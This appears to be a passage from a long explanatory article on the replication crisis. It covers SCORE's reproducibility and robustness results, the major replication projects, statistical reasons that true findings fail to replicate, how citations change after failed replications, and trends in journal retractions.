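*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues), another part of SCORE, looked for the data behind 600 papers. The original authors had made data available for only 144 (24%). The analysts rebuilt some of the missing datasets from public sources and checked 143 papers in total. They reproduced the published numbers exactly for 54% of those papers and at least approximately for 73.5%, meaning within 15% of the original figures, or within 0.05 for p-values.

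The rates depended on how much the original authors had shared. These figures come from the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly from the published ones:

| What the analysts had | Exactly reproduced | Reproduced at least approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 75% | 88% |
| Data only | 43% | 73% |
| Neither, so they rebuilt the dataset from its sources | 11% | 38% |

The low figures in the last row do not show that those papers contain more mistakes, because an analyst who has to guess how the authors cleaned their data may guess wrong. The first row is a better guide to outright errors. In that row, about one paper in eight either gave different results even with the authors' own code or came with materials too incomplete to run. Authors who share their code may also be more careful than those who don't.

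In a third SCORE study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies. For each study, at least five analysts received the data and one of the study's claims, and each tested the claim in the way they thought best. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, found no effect or no clear answer in 24%, and found an effect in the opposite direction in 2%.

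For 34 of the 100 claims, every analyst reached the original conclusion. If each analyst had the same independent 74% chance of agreeing on every claim, all five would have agreed on only about 22% of claims, so the disagreement must have been concentrated in certain studies. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data, which leave analysts more choices. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert did not match the original results more often. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reports that language models given a similar task matched the original conclusion in about 80% of cases.

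The reanalysts also tended to find smaller effects, averaging 0.49 on a standard scale compared with 0.73 in the original papers. They used the original data, so some of the shrinkage in replications probably comes from the original authors' choice of analysis. The reanalysts may have leaned towards small effects themselves, though few of them knew the original study.

The Institute for Replication, which the economist Abel Brodeur runs, has organized reanalyses on a similar scale. Brodeur and colleagues reported in 2024 on 110 papers from leading journals in economics and political science. More than 85% were fully reproducible, probably because many of these journals require authors to provide their data and code. About 70% of the results stayed significant under other reasonable analyses. But about a quarter of the papers contained coding errors more serious than trivial problems such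 as a missing file path.

### Earlier replication projects

Concern about replication grew after a 2012 article in *Nature* by Glenn Begley, who had led cancer research at the biotechnology company Amgen, and the cancer researcher Lee Ellis. They reported that Amgen scientists had tried to confirm 53 "landmark" papers before building drug programmes on them, and had succeeded with six (11%).

Begley and Ellis did not name the 53 papers, publish the data or describe the experiments. Some of the original laboratories had insisted on confidentiality before they would help. Nobody outside Amgen could therefore check the result behind the claim that most cancer findings fail to replicate. Readers could not tell what counted as a confirmation, how closely Amgen had followed the original methods, or whether its scientists had made mistakes.

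Later replication projects published their methods and data. Alongi and colleagues summarize the projects in psychology, economics and cancer biology. In the economics project, which covered 18 studies, the replication rate ranged from 61% to 83% depending on which of four indicators was used.

| Project | Number tested | How the organizers chose them | Criterion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies | From the 2008 issues of three leading journals | Significant, same direction | 36% |
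| Economics, 2016 | 18 experiments | From two leading journals, 2011 to 2014 | Significant, same direction | 61% |
| *Nature* and *Science*, 2018 | 21 social science experiments | From the two journals, 2010 to 2015 | Significant, same direction | 62% |
| Many Labs 2, 2018 | 28 findings | Classic and recent psychology studies that many laboratories could run | Significant, same direction | 54% |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 97 positive effects | From influential papers, 2010 to 2012 | Combination of five criteria | 40% |
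| Brazilian biomedicine, 2025 | 47 experiments | At random from Brazilian papers that used one of three laboratory methods | Five separate criteria | 15% to 45% |
| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers | At random from 54 journals, then by feasibility | Significant, same pattern | 49% |
| Institute for Replication, 2024 | 110 papers | From leading economics and political science journals | Still significant when reanalysed, mostly with the same data | About 70% |

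The last row measures robustness, so it does not show that economics replicates better than psychology. The other rows are not directly comparable either. The 2015 psychology project and SCORE differ by 13 percentage points, but they used different journals, years and sample sizes. Projects that recruit more participants find significant effects more often, even if the original findings are no better. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimates that the larger samples in the psychology, economics and *Nature* and *Science* projects raised their replication rates by 30% to 36% compared with samples of the original size.

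In almost every project, the replications found smaller effects than the original studies. They were about half as large in the 2015 psychology project, and the median effect in cancer biology was 85% smaller. The cancer project also repeated 15 experiments that had originally shown no effect. Twelve (80%) replicated, twice the rate for positive results. This would be expected if journals select for positive results, since that selection exaggerates published positive effects and lets few null results through.

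### How true findings fail to replicate

A true effect can fail to replicate because the original study overestimated its size. Replicators usually base their sample size on the published effect size, so if that is too large, they recruit too few people to detect the effect reliably.

Suppose that 100 real effects are each published from a study with 36% power, roughly the median in psychology. At that power, selection for significance inflates the published estimates to about 1.65 times the true effects on average. A second team then tries to replicate each study, with enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the published size. If the published estimates were accurate, 20 of the 100 replications would fail. Because the estimates are inflated, the replications have an average power of only about 43%, so about 57 fail even though all 100 effects are real.

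More generally, if the published estimate is k times the true effect, the replication succeeds with probability

Φ(2.80 / k − 1.96),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below x. The significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and an effect of 2.80 standard errors gives 80% power. For the typical SCORE replication, with 99.6% power to detect the published effect, 4.61 takes the place of 2.80.

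| Published estimate compared with the true effect | True effects that fail, 80% planned power | True effects that fail, 99.6% planned power |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% | Under 1% |
| 1.5 times as large | 54% | 13% |
| 2 times as large | 71% | 36% |
| 2.5 times as large | 80% | 55% |

The organizers of the 2018 project to replicate *Nature* and *Science* papers allowed for some exaggeration in the published effect sizes. *Optimal multiple testing under family-wise error control* (2026) describes how they began with samples that gave 90% power to detect an effect three quarters as large as the original, then ran a larger second stage if a replication failed. If all the true effects had been half their published size, about 42% of the replications would have failed the first stage, so the second stage was worth running.

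In SCORE, the median original effect was 2.5 times the median replication effect. If every original finding were real but exaggerated by that factor, 45% of the replications would succeed, according to the bottom row of the table, which is close to the observed 49%. But if half the original findings were false positives and the other half were true and accurately measured, nearly all of the true ones would replicate, along with 2.5% of the false ones, for a success rate of 51%. A replication rate near 50% can therefore occur whether none of the original findings are false positives or half of them are. Bird gives a third possible explanation for a low rate, arguing that even careful fields produce many failures if most of their hypotheses are false.

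The effect sizes help rule out the simplest version of the first explanation, in which every published effect was real but 2.5 times too large. In that case, almost every replication would have found a smaller effect than the original. In SCORE, the replication effect was smaller for 80% of papers and 70% of claims. If half the findings were false and half were accurate, about 75% of replications would have found a smaller effect, because even an accurate finding comes out smaller half the time by chance. But a mixture of accurate findings and greatly exaggerated true ones would give much the same result, so the comparison shows that the exaggeration was uneven but not how many of the effects don't exist.

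### Estimates of how many findings were false

Two analyses take into account the strength of the original evidence. In one, Vu and Faridani estimated how likely a published finding is to be significant again in a study of the same size. For a finding with a p-value of 0.05, the chance is about 25% in experimental economics and lower, down to 10%, in psychology and social science more broadly. In economics, a p-value of 0.01 raises the chance to only 40%, and an 80% chance requires a p-value below 0.00006. One in six of the economics findings had a p-value that low.

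Most of these findings may be true even though their odds of replicating are low. For an economics finding with a p-value of 0.05, Vu and Faridani put the chance that the true effect is close to zero at 16%. That chance falls to 2% if a same-sized replication succeeds, but rises only to 21% if it fails, because a replication of that size would probably fail even if the effect were real. One such failure is therefore weak evidence against a finding. SCORE's replications were usually larger than the originals, so their failures should be stronger evidence.

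Schimmack, in *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences*, analysed 222 significant findings from SCORE and the 2015 psychology project. His method infers the studies' average power from how far their results cleared the significance threshold, correcting for journals' preference for significant results. He estimated that 68% of the findings should have replicated in studies of the original size, but only about 42% did. He also estimated that at most 6% of the original findings were false positives, with a margin of error extending up to 26%.

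Schimmack concluded that selection explains only part of the shrinkage and that many effects really were smaller in the replications. To find out why, he looked at the findings with the strongest original evidence, which should almost always replicate. He had two language models score how closely each replication matched the original in its participants, materials and other respects. Of 24 close replications, 21 succeeded, compared with six of 12 looser ones. One of the three close replications that failed was of a study on whether plumbing firms choose names beginning with "A" or a number to appear first in the *Yellow Pages*, but customers were using Google by the time of the replication in 2020.

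The plumbing study may well have been right about its time, so it would be misleading to call the replication's failure an error in the original. But 36 studies are few, and the language models scored replication reports that may have revealed the outcome, which could have influenced the scores. Apart from correcting for selection, Schimmack's method also takes the original test results at face value. If researchers tried several analyses and reported the best, the results would look stronger than they were, and the method would overestimate how many should replicate. SCORE's reanalysts found smaller effects in the same data, which suggests that this happened at least sometimes.

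### Differences in setting and skill

Scientists whose work fails to replicate often reply that the second team did something differently. Daniel Gilbert, Gary King and two colleagues made the best-known version of this argument in a 2016 comment in *Science* on the 2015 psychology project. They thought that some replications departed too far from the originals. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. They also pointed out that some failures would occur by chance even if all the findings were true, and that the project had usually tested each finding only once.

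The project had asked the original researchers to approve its replication plans. About 60% of the replications succeeded when the original researchers had endorsed the plan, compared with about 15% when they had not. Gilbert and colleagues took this difference as a sign that poor replications had caused many failures, and concluded that the data were consistent with a very high rate of replication.

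Members of the original project replied in the same issue that this was one interpretation among several. Authors might withhold approval of a replication plan because they know their effect is fragile, in which case a better plan would not help. The replicators thought the data did not yet support an optimistic or a pessimistic conclusion.

The two explanations lead to different predictions, which a project called Many Labs 5 tested. Ebersole and colleagues (2020) took ten studies from the 2015 project whose original authors had raised concerns about the replication plans beforehand. Nine of the ten had failed to replicate. Experts, including original authors where possible, helped revise the plans. Several laboratories then ran each study under both the old plan and the revised one, with a median of nearly 1,300 participants per study.

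If poor plans had caused the failures, the revised plans should have produced larger effects. The median correlation was 0.05 under the revised plans, compared with 0.04 under the old ones and 0.37 in the original studies. Combining all the evidence, including the original studies, Ebersole and colleagues estimated that the effects were on average 78% smaller than first published. Poor plans therefore do not explain the failures to replicate these ten studies. Ten studies is a small sample, though. The revisions could also fix only problems the experts thought to mention, so an unknown difference between the original and later participants could still explain the failures.

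Many Labs 2 tested more broadly whether differences in setting explain failed replications. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 findings with about 15,000 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Findings that failed overall tended to fail nearly everywhere, so the choice of country does not explain most of the failures. But these were short tasks that people can complete on a computer, and a study of schools or housing markets may depend much more on where and when researchers carry it out.

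SCORE's organizers accept that setting and skill can matter. Tyner and colleagues write that one failed replication does not show that the original research was wrong, since the replicators may have been unlucky, changed something important or made a mistake. They add that a successful replication does not prove the original interpretation, because both studies can share a faulty measure, such as the diaries in the imaginary sleep trial.

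### Whether half is a low rate

Rubin's *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* objects to calling SCORE's result low, because nobody has said what the rate should be. A field could replicate nearly everything by studying only what it already understood, but it would discover nothing. Testing bold ideas should be expected to produce many findings that don't replicate. Rubin suggests comparing the observed rate with what researchers expect instead. In six projects, forecasters expected on average about 63% of findings to replicate, and about 50% did. He doubts that this 13-percentage-point gap is a crisis, and would rather lower people's expectations.

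This is a reasonable answer to critics who think that every failure reflects bad science, but it is less useful to people outside the field. The forecasters were mostly researchers who volunteered to predict replications, so they probably knew more about the problem than a doctor, journalist or civil servant who reads one paper. Such a reader needs to know how far to trust that paper, whether or not the replication rate is right for science as a whole. Rubin and the SCORE team largely agree on this, since Tyner and colleagues also wrote that the problem to solve is overconfidence.

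### Whether anyone could see the failures coming

If researchers can predict which findings will fail to replicate, some of the weaknesses were visible before anyone collected new data, and a reviewer might have noticed them. Several projects have used prediction markets to test whether researchers can do this. Traders buy and sell contracts that might pay one dollar if a finding replicates, so a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance.

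Dreber and colleagues (2015) set up prediction markets for 41 studies in the psychology project, and the prices predicted the right outcome 71% of the time. A survey of the same traders was right 58% of the time. Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled the markets from four projects, covering 103 findings, and found that they were right 73% of the time. About half of these findings replicated, so predicting success for all of them would have been right only about half the time. Biomedical researchers in the Brazilian project could also predict to some extent which experiments would replicate.

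Much of what the traders knew may have come from the papers themselves. Vu and Faridani made forecasts using only each finding's original p-value and the overall pattern of p-values in its field, and their forecasts had a smaller average squared error than the markets' did. Schimmack estimates that the expected replication rate rises from 54% for barely significant findings to over 90% for the strongest. Reviewers can read a p-value in a minute, so these results suggest that journals could prevent some failures by treating barely significant findings as provisional, even when reviewers find no mistake in them.

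Computers have done less well at predicting replication when given whole papers. DARPA had hoped that SCORE would lead to automated ratings of research claims. The programme's teams tried three methods, but none consistently predicted which claims would replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*. Earlier studies had reported more success with machine predictions.

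Accurate forecasts of replication failure do not show that the original authors made an error. A trader who expects a failure may think the effect is absent, real but exaggerated, or dependent on circumstances the replicators won't match, and the market pays out the same way in each case. Forecasts of effect sizes are more informative. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) proposes to predict a planned replication's result from earlier studies of the same effect. Such a forecast can account for publication bias and differences in study design, and because it is made before the data come in, nobody can adjust it afterwards to explain away a disappointing result.

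### A study of the failures

In SCORE alone, 123 claims did not replicate by the standard of statistical significance. To learn how many of these failures were errors in the original papers, researchers could draw 100 at random and run the same checks on each. They would first rerun the original analysis on the original data. Several analysts would then test the claim independently. Finally, groups of laboratories would run two large replications, one matching the original participants and setting as closely as possible and one in a deliberately different setting.

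| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The original data do not give the published numbers | A slip in calculation or reporting |
| The numbers are right, but most analysts find no effect in the same data | A claim that depended on one choice of analysis |
| The data support the claim, but both large replications find an effect near zero | A false positive |
| Only the replication in the original setting finds the effect | A true finding that does not generalize |
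| Both find the effect, but much smaller than published | A true finding that the original study exaggerated |
| Both find the effect at about its published size | A mistake or bad luck in the first replication |

The replications would have to be much larger than SCORE's. To have a 90% chance of detecting a quarter of the median original effect, a study needs about 2,700 participants, while the median SCORE replication had 545. Replicating each of 100 claims twice would then take 540,000 participants if each took part in only one study. Many Labs 2 needed fewer people because each completed about half of its 28 short studies, which gave it around 7,000 participants per finding. Sharing participants this way works for questionnaires and computer tasks but not for most field experiments. Researchers would also have to decide beforehand how small an effect counts as none, since no sample is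 large enough to prove that an effect is exactly zero.

A random sample of the successful replications should go through the same checks. Some will have repeated a flaw in the original design, and counting only failures would miss these errors. With 100 failed claims, the study could estimate the share that were errors in the original to within about ten percentage points. It could not settle cases like the plumbers' names, where the setting no longer exists.

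## What happens to a claim after a replication fails

Few people attempt replications. A failed replication corrects an error only if other researchers hear of it, believe it, and change what they cite, teach and build on.

### How rarely anyone tries

Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012), in *Replications in Psychology Research*, searched everything that 100 leading psychology journals had published since 1900. About 1.6% of the papers used the term "replication". They read a random 500 of those and found that 68% were actual replications, so replications made up about 1.07% of all papers. Most replications reported success, but success was less common when the replication and the original study had no author in common.

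*Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* (Hüffmeier and Kühner, 2024) still gives that figure for psychology, and 0.1% for economics. It reports at best a very slight rise over the decades in some fields and perhaps a fall in others. Journals do little to change this. In 2022, 73% of social psychology journals did not mention replications on their websites, and 2% discouraged them.

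Counts of replications miss some relevant work. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, point out that many studies test an old hypothesis in a new way but aren't labeled as replications, possibly because the label makes them harder to publish. But replicators tend to choose highly cited findings. If 1% of papers are replications and several of them test the same famous result, fewer than 1% of papers are ever independently tested.

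### Citations after a failure

Most research on what happens after a failed replication counts citations, on the assumption that scientists cite a paper less once they stop believing it. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) followed 80 papers from the 2015 psychology project, the economics project and the *Nature* and *Science* project. Half of them had failed to replicate. Those papers drew about 16 more citations a year than the ones that replicated. After the replications were published, the gap narrowed by only an estimated 1.2 citations a year, with a margin of error that runs from a slight widening to a narrowing of about three.

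The gap existed before the replications appeared, so it mostly reflects which findings attract attention. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but they could not test this.

Two other studies used the psychology project alone. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, estimated that failed replications lowered citations by 5% to 9% relative to successful ones across 98 articles, an effect not statistically distinguishable from zero. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, also found little evidence that citations changed in response to 95 of the project's replications, whichever definition of success or comparison group he used.

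In *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (2021), Coupé and Reed started with 204 replicated economics papers, 54% of which had negative replications. They matched as many as they could with papers that nobody had replicated, from the same year and field and with nearly the same citation history. They found no evidence that a negative replication reduced a paper's citations over the next three years, and using five years instead did not change their conclusions.

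Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found that citations fell after a failed replication. They collected 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and modeled how citations to such papers rise and fall with age. After a failure, predicted citations dropped 14%, from 24.1 to 20.8 a year, and the shortfall grew over time. The immediate drop disappeared in one of their alternative models, but the growing shortfall remained in all of them.

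### Why the studies disagree

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Clark and colleagues calculated that they needed about 100 failed replications to detect the immediate drop reliably, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had 40. The estimated decline of 5% to 9% is consistent with no decline, but also with a decline of 14%. The studies that found no adjustment in psychology also drew on the same 2015 project, so they are less independent than they look. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy stopped counting citations at the end of 2019, about a year after the *Nature* and *Science* replications appeared, while Clark and colleagues counted to the end of 2022, so a slow decline would show up mainly in the longer study.

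Coupé and Reed's result is harder to explain this way, but close matches are easiest to find for rarely cited papers. In their most tightly matched sample, the median replicated paper had only six citations in total when its replication appeared, so its citation rate had little room to fall.

The decline that Clark and colleagues found may also have causes other than the replications. They compared failed papers only with the same papers at earlier dates, so anything else that turned psychologists away from older work at the time would look like an effect of failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data suggest this is a real danger. After the replication projects came out, even the papers that had replicated received eight or nine fewer citations a year than their trend predicted. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that criticism of past methods, or related studies, could have produced the decline.

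These studies differ on whether a paper's citations fall by about a seventh or hardly at all after a failed replication. None of them supports the idea that a failed replication usually ends a paper's influence.

### What a citation can mean

Even a precise citation count would be a poor measure of belief, because some authors cite a paper to criticize it or only because they borrowed its procedure. If 12% of the citations after a failure were critical and none had been before, the 14% decline that Clark and colleagues estimated would mean a 24% decline in noncritical citations.

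A falling citation count can also mislead. *Psychology, replication & beyond* (2016) observes that psychologists largely abandon hypotheses because they lose interest, so a paper's citations can fall without anyone having changed their mind about its claim. A claim that everyone accepts may lose citations too, because authors no longer think it needs a reference.

Papers that cite a study after a failed replication rarely mention the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that 12% of such citations acknowledged it. Von Hippel found that under 3% of articles citing the original studies also cited the replication, but his sample included successful replications, which authors have less reason to mention.

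In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) chose four psychological effects for which teams in many laboratories had tested between 23 and 211 times as many people as the original studies and found no effect. They then classified 604 articles that had cited the original studies before or after the replications.

Ego depletion is the idea that using willpower leaves less of it for the next task. In the year before a replication failed to find the effect, 79% of citations to the classic 1998 paper were favourable, and afterwards 77% were. In 2019, only 18% of the articles that cited the paper mentioned the replication. Researchers responded more to the failed replication of facial feedback, the claim that making people smile improves their mood. Favourable citations to the original paper fell from 88% to 78%, and the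 share of citing articles that also cited the replication rose from 13% to 41% in three years. The original paper's yearly citations fell from 56 to 41, while other papers from the same journal and year were gaining citations.

It can be reasonable to keep believing the original study if one has an answer to the replication. Sixty of the articles cited both studies and still favoured the original, and about half of these gave an argument, usually that the replicators had changed something important. Most of the defenders were not protecting their own work. Of 45 articles with such arguments, three were written or co-written by an original author and nine by a past collaborator of one. Most authors, however, cited the original as if nobody had tested it again, which is harder to defend.

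Many researchers who cite a paper after a failed replication may not know about the failure. Holzmeister and colleagues blame the large replication projects, which publicize an overall replication rate but make the individual results hard to find. They describe a tool, released in 2026, that links a database of replications to the reference manager Zotero. It could alert researchers who are about to cite a paper that failed to replicate, but it is too new for anyone to know whether they will heed the alerts.

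### The serotonin transporter gene and depression

A claim can persist for decades, much longer than the few years that citation studies cover. One of the best documented examples involves the gene for the protein that carries serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, back into nerve cells. Common antidepressants block this protein. The DNA that controls the gene comes in a short and a long version, and in 1996 Lesch and colleagues linked the short version to anxious personality traits.

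In 2003, Caspi and colleagues reported in *Science* on 847 New Zealanders followed since early childhood. Among those who had been through at least four stressful events in five years, 33% of people with a short version of one gene became depressed, compared with 17% of people with two long versions. This seemed to explain why hardship makes some people ill but not others. Follow-up studies were cheap because they needed only DNA samples and a questionnaire. The journalist Ed Yong, writing in *The Atlantic* in 2019, counted at least 450 research papers on the gene.

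| Year | Analysis | Data | Does the short version raise the risk of depression under stress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Caspi and colleagues | 847 people | Yes |
| 2009 | Risch and colleagues | 14 studies, 14,250 people | No |
| 2011 | Karg and colleagues | 54 studies, 40,749 people | Yes |
| 2018 | Culverhouse and colleagues | 31 datasets, 38,802 people | No |
| 2019 | Border and colleagues | Samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people | No |

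After the 2009 analysis found no effect, Caspi and colleagues replied that studies with careful interviews about stress tended to find the effect, while those with brief questionnaires missed it. Karg and colleagues then pooled a wider set of studies, including some on childhood abuse and serious illness, and found the effect. When they pooled only the studies in the 2009 analysis, they did not find it.

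In Nissen and colleagues' model, false claims persist because of selective publication, which probably also distorted the studies that Karg and colleagues pooled. Duncan and Keller (2011) reviewed ten years of psychiatric research on how particular genes interact with the environment and found that 96% of first reports were positive, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

Culverhouse and colleagues avoided much of the problem by getting research groups to agree on an analysis in advance and run it on their own data, whether or not they had published on the question. Border and colleagues went further and tested 18 genes that researchers had long favoured as causes of depression. As a group, these genes were no more closely related to depression than other genes. Border and colleagues measured stress and depression more crudely than a long interview would, so they could have missed a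 small effect of one kind of stress. But an effect as large as the one in the 2003 paper would be hard to miss in samples of that size.

By then many geneticists had moved on, largely because they had a better method. Cheap DNA chips let them test hundreds of thousands of variants at once. Because they were running so many tests, they had to adopt a very strict significance threshold and pool their samples. A 2013 analysis with about 9,000 depressed patients found no reliable variants. A 2018 analysis with about 135,000 found 44 regions of the genome, each with a tiny effect.

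The early studies had little chance of detecting effects this small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a common variant that raises the odds of depression by 5%, a study with equal numbers of depressed and healthy people would need about 27,000 participants at the usual 5% significance threshold, and around 140,000 at the strict one. Detecting an interaction between the variant and stress would take even more participants.

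Journals also changed their rules. In 2012 *Behavior Genetics* announced that it would normally publish studies of single candidate genes only if they were well powered, corrected for multiple tests and included a replication. But laboratories outside genetics could publish elsewhere, and papers on the short version have continued to appear since 2019. Specialists abandoned the claim first, which left it with the readers least able to judge it.

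### The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011 the OPERA physics collaboration announced that neutrinos, particles that pass almost freely through rock, had travelled faster than light. The team had timed a beam from CERN, near Geneva, to a detector 730 kilometres away at Gran Sasso in Italy, and measured the neutrinos arriving about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team had already spent months looking for a mistake, and it asked other physicists to help find one.

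Theorists quickly gave reasons for doubt. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had crossed about 168,000 light years and reached Earth within hours of its light, but at the speed OPERA reported they would have arrived four years early. In November the team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses and got the same result, but both measurements relied on the same faulty timing system. In February 2012 the team disclosed that a badly connected optical fibre had probably delayed a clock signal. In March a neighbouring detector, ICARUS, found that neutrinos from the same source travelled at the speed of light, and by June OPERA and three other experiments at Gran Sasso agreed.

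Correcting the neutrino result took nine months, while 16 years passed between Caspi's paper and Border's. Physicists could compare one number with a precise prediction and check it with a second detector in the same laboratory. When a depression study found no effect, it was always possible that it had measured the wrong kind of stress or studied the wrong people. The neutrino result also contradicted what nearly every physicist believed, which gave them a strong reason to challenge it. The serotonin claim fitted what many psychiatrists already thought, and small studies supporting it could be published.

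These extreme cases do not show how fast physics or psychiatry corrects an ordinary error, because a wrong but unsurprising result in physics would not have attracted four experiments.

### Asking researchers what they believe

Instead of studying citations, one could ask scientists what they think. Hardwicke and colleagues cite a study in which research psychologists revised their beliefs after seeing replication results, but only modestly. They caution that people may answer differently when they know researchers are watching.

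*Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (2013) reports experiments in which belief in a finding dropped sharply when its original authors acknowledged that new data had invalidated it. But a survey in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021) found that researchers who lose confidence in their own published results rarely say so publicly.

Holzmeister and colleagues cite an estimate that a failed replication in the 2015 psychology project should lower the typical probability that a hypothesis is true from 56% to 6%. A failure in a small replication should lower it much less, as Vu and Faridani's figures for economics showed.

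A better test would start measuring researchers' beliefs before the replications begin. A project could choose 100 claims, replicate a random half of them first, and replicate the rest five years later. Each year, it would ask 100 randomly chosen researchers who work on each topic how likely the claim is to be true and how large they expect the effect to be. It would eventually pay them according to how well they predicted the results of further large studies, so those who favored a colleague's claim out of loyalty would earn less if it was wrong. Answers about the claims not yet replicated would show how much beliefs change without a replication.

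If half of the first 50 replications failed, the project would compare those 25 claims with the waiting claims that later failed too. If the two groups were similar in size and changes in average belief typically varied by 15 percentage points between claims, the project could reliably detect a difference of about 12 points between the groups. That would be enough to tell whether average belief fell from 56% to 6% or only to 50%. The project should also ask doctors, teachers and others who use the findings, because specialists may abandon a claim years before other people hear that it failed.

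## How many flawed papers are corrected or retracted

Readers who never hear that a finding failed to replicate may still see a correction or retraction notice on the paper. Journals now retract about two in a thousand papers. Researchers who look for flaws find them in a much larger share of papers, although many of those flaws call for a correction rather than a retraction.

### Retractions each year

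Journals issued more than 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, a record, according to *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025). They issued more than 9,000 in 2024 and more than 5,000 in the first eight months of 2025. Other databases search different sources, so their totals differ. RetractBASE, an open database in Spain, lists 6,844 notices for 2025, 18.5% fewer than for 2024.

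Nobody has a total for 2026 yet. The best indication is the database kept by Retraction Watch, a website that tracks retractions. It held more than 64,000 entries in April 2026, according to Bradford's *Rising Retraction Rates*, and more than 66,000 on 22 August, according to the newsletter Popular Epistemology (2026). Allowing for rounding, it grew by 1,000 to 3,000 entries in four and a half months, or roughly 2,700 to 8,000 a year. That range is too wide to show whether 2026 will have more or fewer retractions than 2025.

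Much of the 2023 peak came from one publisher, Hindawi. Wiley bought the open-access publisher in 2021 and later found that paper mills had infiltrated many of its journals. Paper mills are businesses that sell authorship of fabricated or worthless manuscripts. *A Record Number of Scientific Papers Were Retracted in 2024 and 2025*, from the newsletter hrnews1, reports over 8,000 retractions from Hindawi journals by 2023 and over 11,300 eventually. If most of the 8,000 fell in 2023, they made up more than half of that year's notices. Smaller batches also affect the totals. *Heliyon*, an Elsevier journal, went from 24 retractions in 2024 to 612 notices in 2025, about 9% of RetractBASE's total for the year. A high yearly total may therefore mean only that a publisher has dealt with a backlog.

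### Counting by year of publication

Measuring how likely a paper is to be retracted requires tracking papers from the year they were published. Dividing the number of retraction notices issued in 2023 by the number of papers published in 2023 mixes two groups, because most of the papers retracted that year were older.

Retraction counts also make recent papers look more reliable than they are, because many retractions haven't happened yet. Suppose journals will eventually retract 200 of the 100,000 papers a field published in one year, but only 40 of them within a year of publication. Someone who counts after one year will find a rate of 0.04%, a fifth of the final 0.2%. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, found a median delay of about two years between publication and retraction, and left out papers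 published after 2021 for this reason.

One estimate of the rate for papers from 2021 is 0.12%. Zhou and colleagues found about 0.41% for papers from 2022, a year with many paper-mill products, and 0.11% for 2000 to 2024 as a whole. Their database covers fewer papers, which raises the rate. A report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine gives less than 0.22% for any single year, according to UA.News' *National Academies call for faster corrections or retractions of scientific papers*. Two per thousand is a fair summary of these figures, but it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

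Venturini and colleagues estimate that the retraction rate has doubled about every five and a half years since 1992. The rise could reflect closer scrutiny rather than worse research. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, compares it to cancer screening, which finds more cases because more people are looking. Differences between fields and countries are also hard to interpret, because some may be scrutinized more than others. From 2000 to 2024, journals retracted 32 of every 10,000 papers in electrical engineering and computer science, but only about three in physics. Chemistry World's *More than half of all retracted papers are from China, analysis finds* reports from a preprint that Chinese institutions appear on 52% of the retracted papers in a sample from ten publishers, although China produced 16.5% of all research in the period.

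Recent averages for the delay before retraction, like recent retraction rates, leave out the slowest retractions. For example, a paper from 2022 that will take ten years to retract is not yet counted. Palmer's *Retractions occurring more quickly* describes a study in which the average delay fell from about 50 months before 2002 to about 24 months afterwards, but the researchers warned that some of the recent bad papers might not have been recognized yet. *Nature* retracted one paper after 22 years and nearly 4,500 citations, according to The Jakarta Post's *How academic journals profit from scientific mistakes* (2026).

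### Misconduct and honest error

Bradford reports that, as of April 2026, misconduct, defined broadly to include other ethical violations, accounted for 60% of retractions. In 2012, Fang, Steen and Casadevall attributed 67% of 2,047 biomedical retractions to misconduct and 21% to error. They compared the retraction notices with other records, such as investigation reports, and reclassified some retractions from error to fraud.

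Slides from the National Academies quote a 2018 count in which nearly 40% of retraction notices did not mention misconduct. Not all of those retractions were for honest mistakes, because a journal may leave misconduct out of a notice if it fears a lawsuit or never learned what happened. Honest errors probably accounted for closer to a fifth of retractions, at least before the mass retractions. Fraud has since become more prominent. Zhou and colleagues link over 6,400 retractions in 2024 and 2025 to fake peer review, in which authors arrange favourable reports from invented or complicit reviewers. They also link 2,300 retractions to paper mills and 2,100 to AI-generated text, with some papers in more than one group.

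In RetractBASE, methodological flaws account for only 1.9% of the records. Flawed designs and unsupported conclusions, which made up many of the planted errors in the *BMJ* experiments, hardly ever lead to a retraction. STAT's *Mistakes happen in research papers. But corrections often don't* (2023) explains that the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, recommends correcting a paper when only a small part is faulty and retracting it when the flaws could affect its findings. By that standard, many honest errors would qualify for retraction. Scientists may avoid the word "retraction" because it suggests fraud, and Alberts and colleagues proposed calling the honest cases "voluntary withdrawals".

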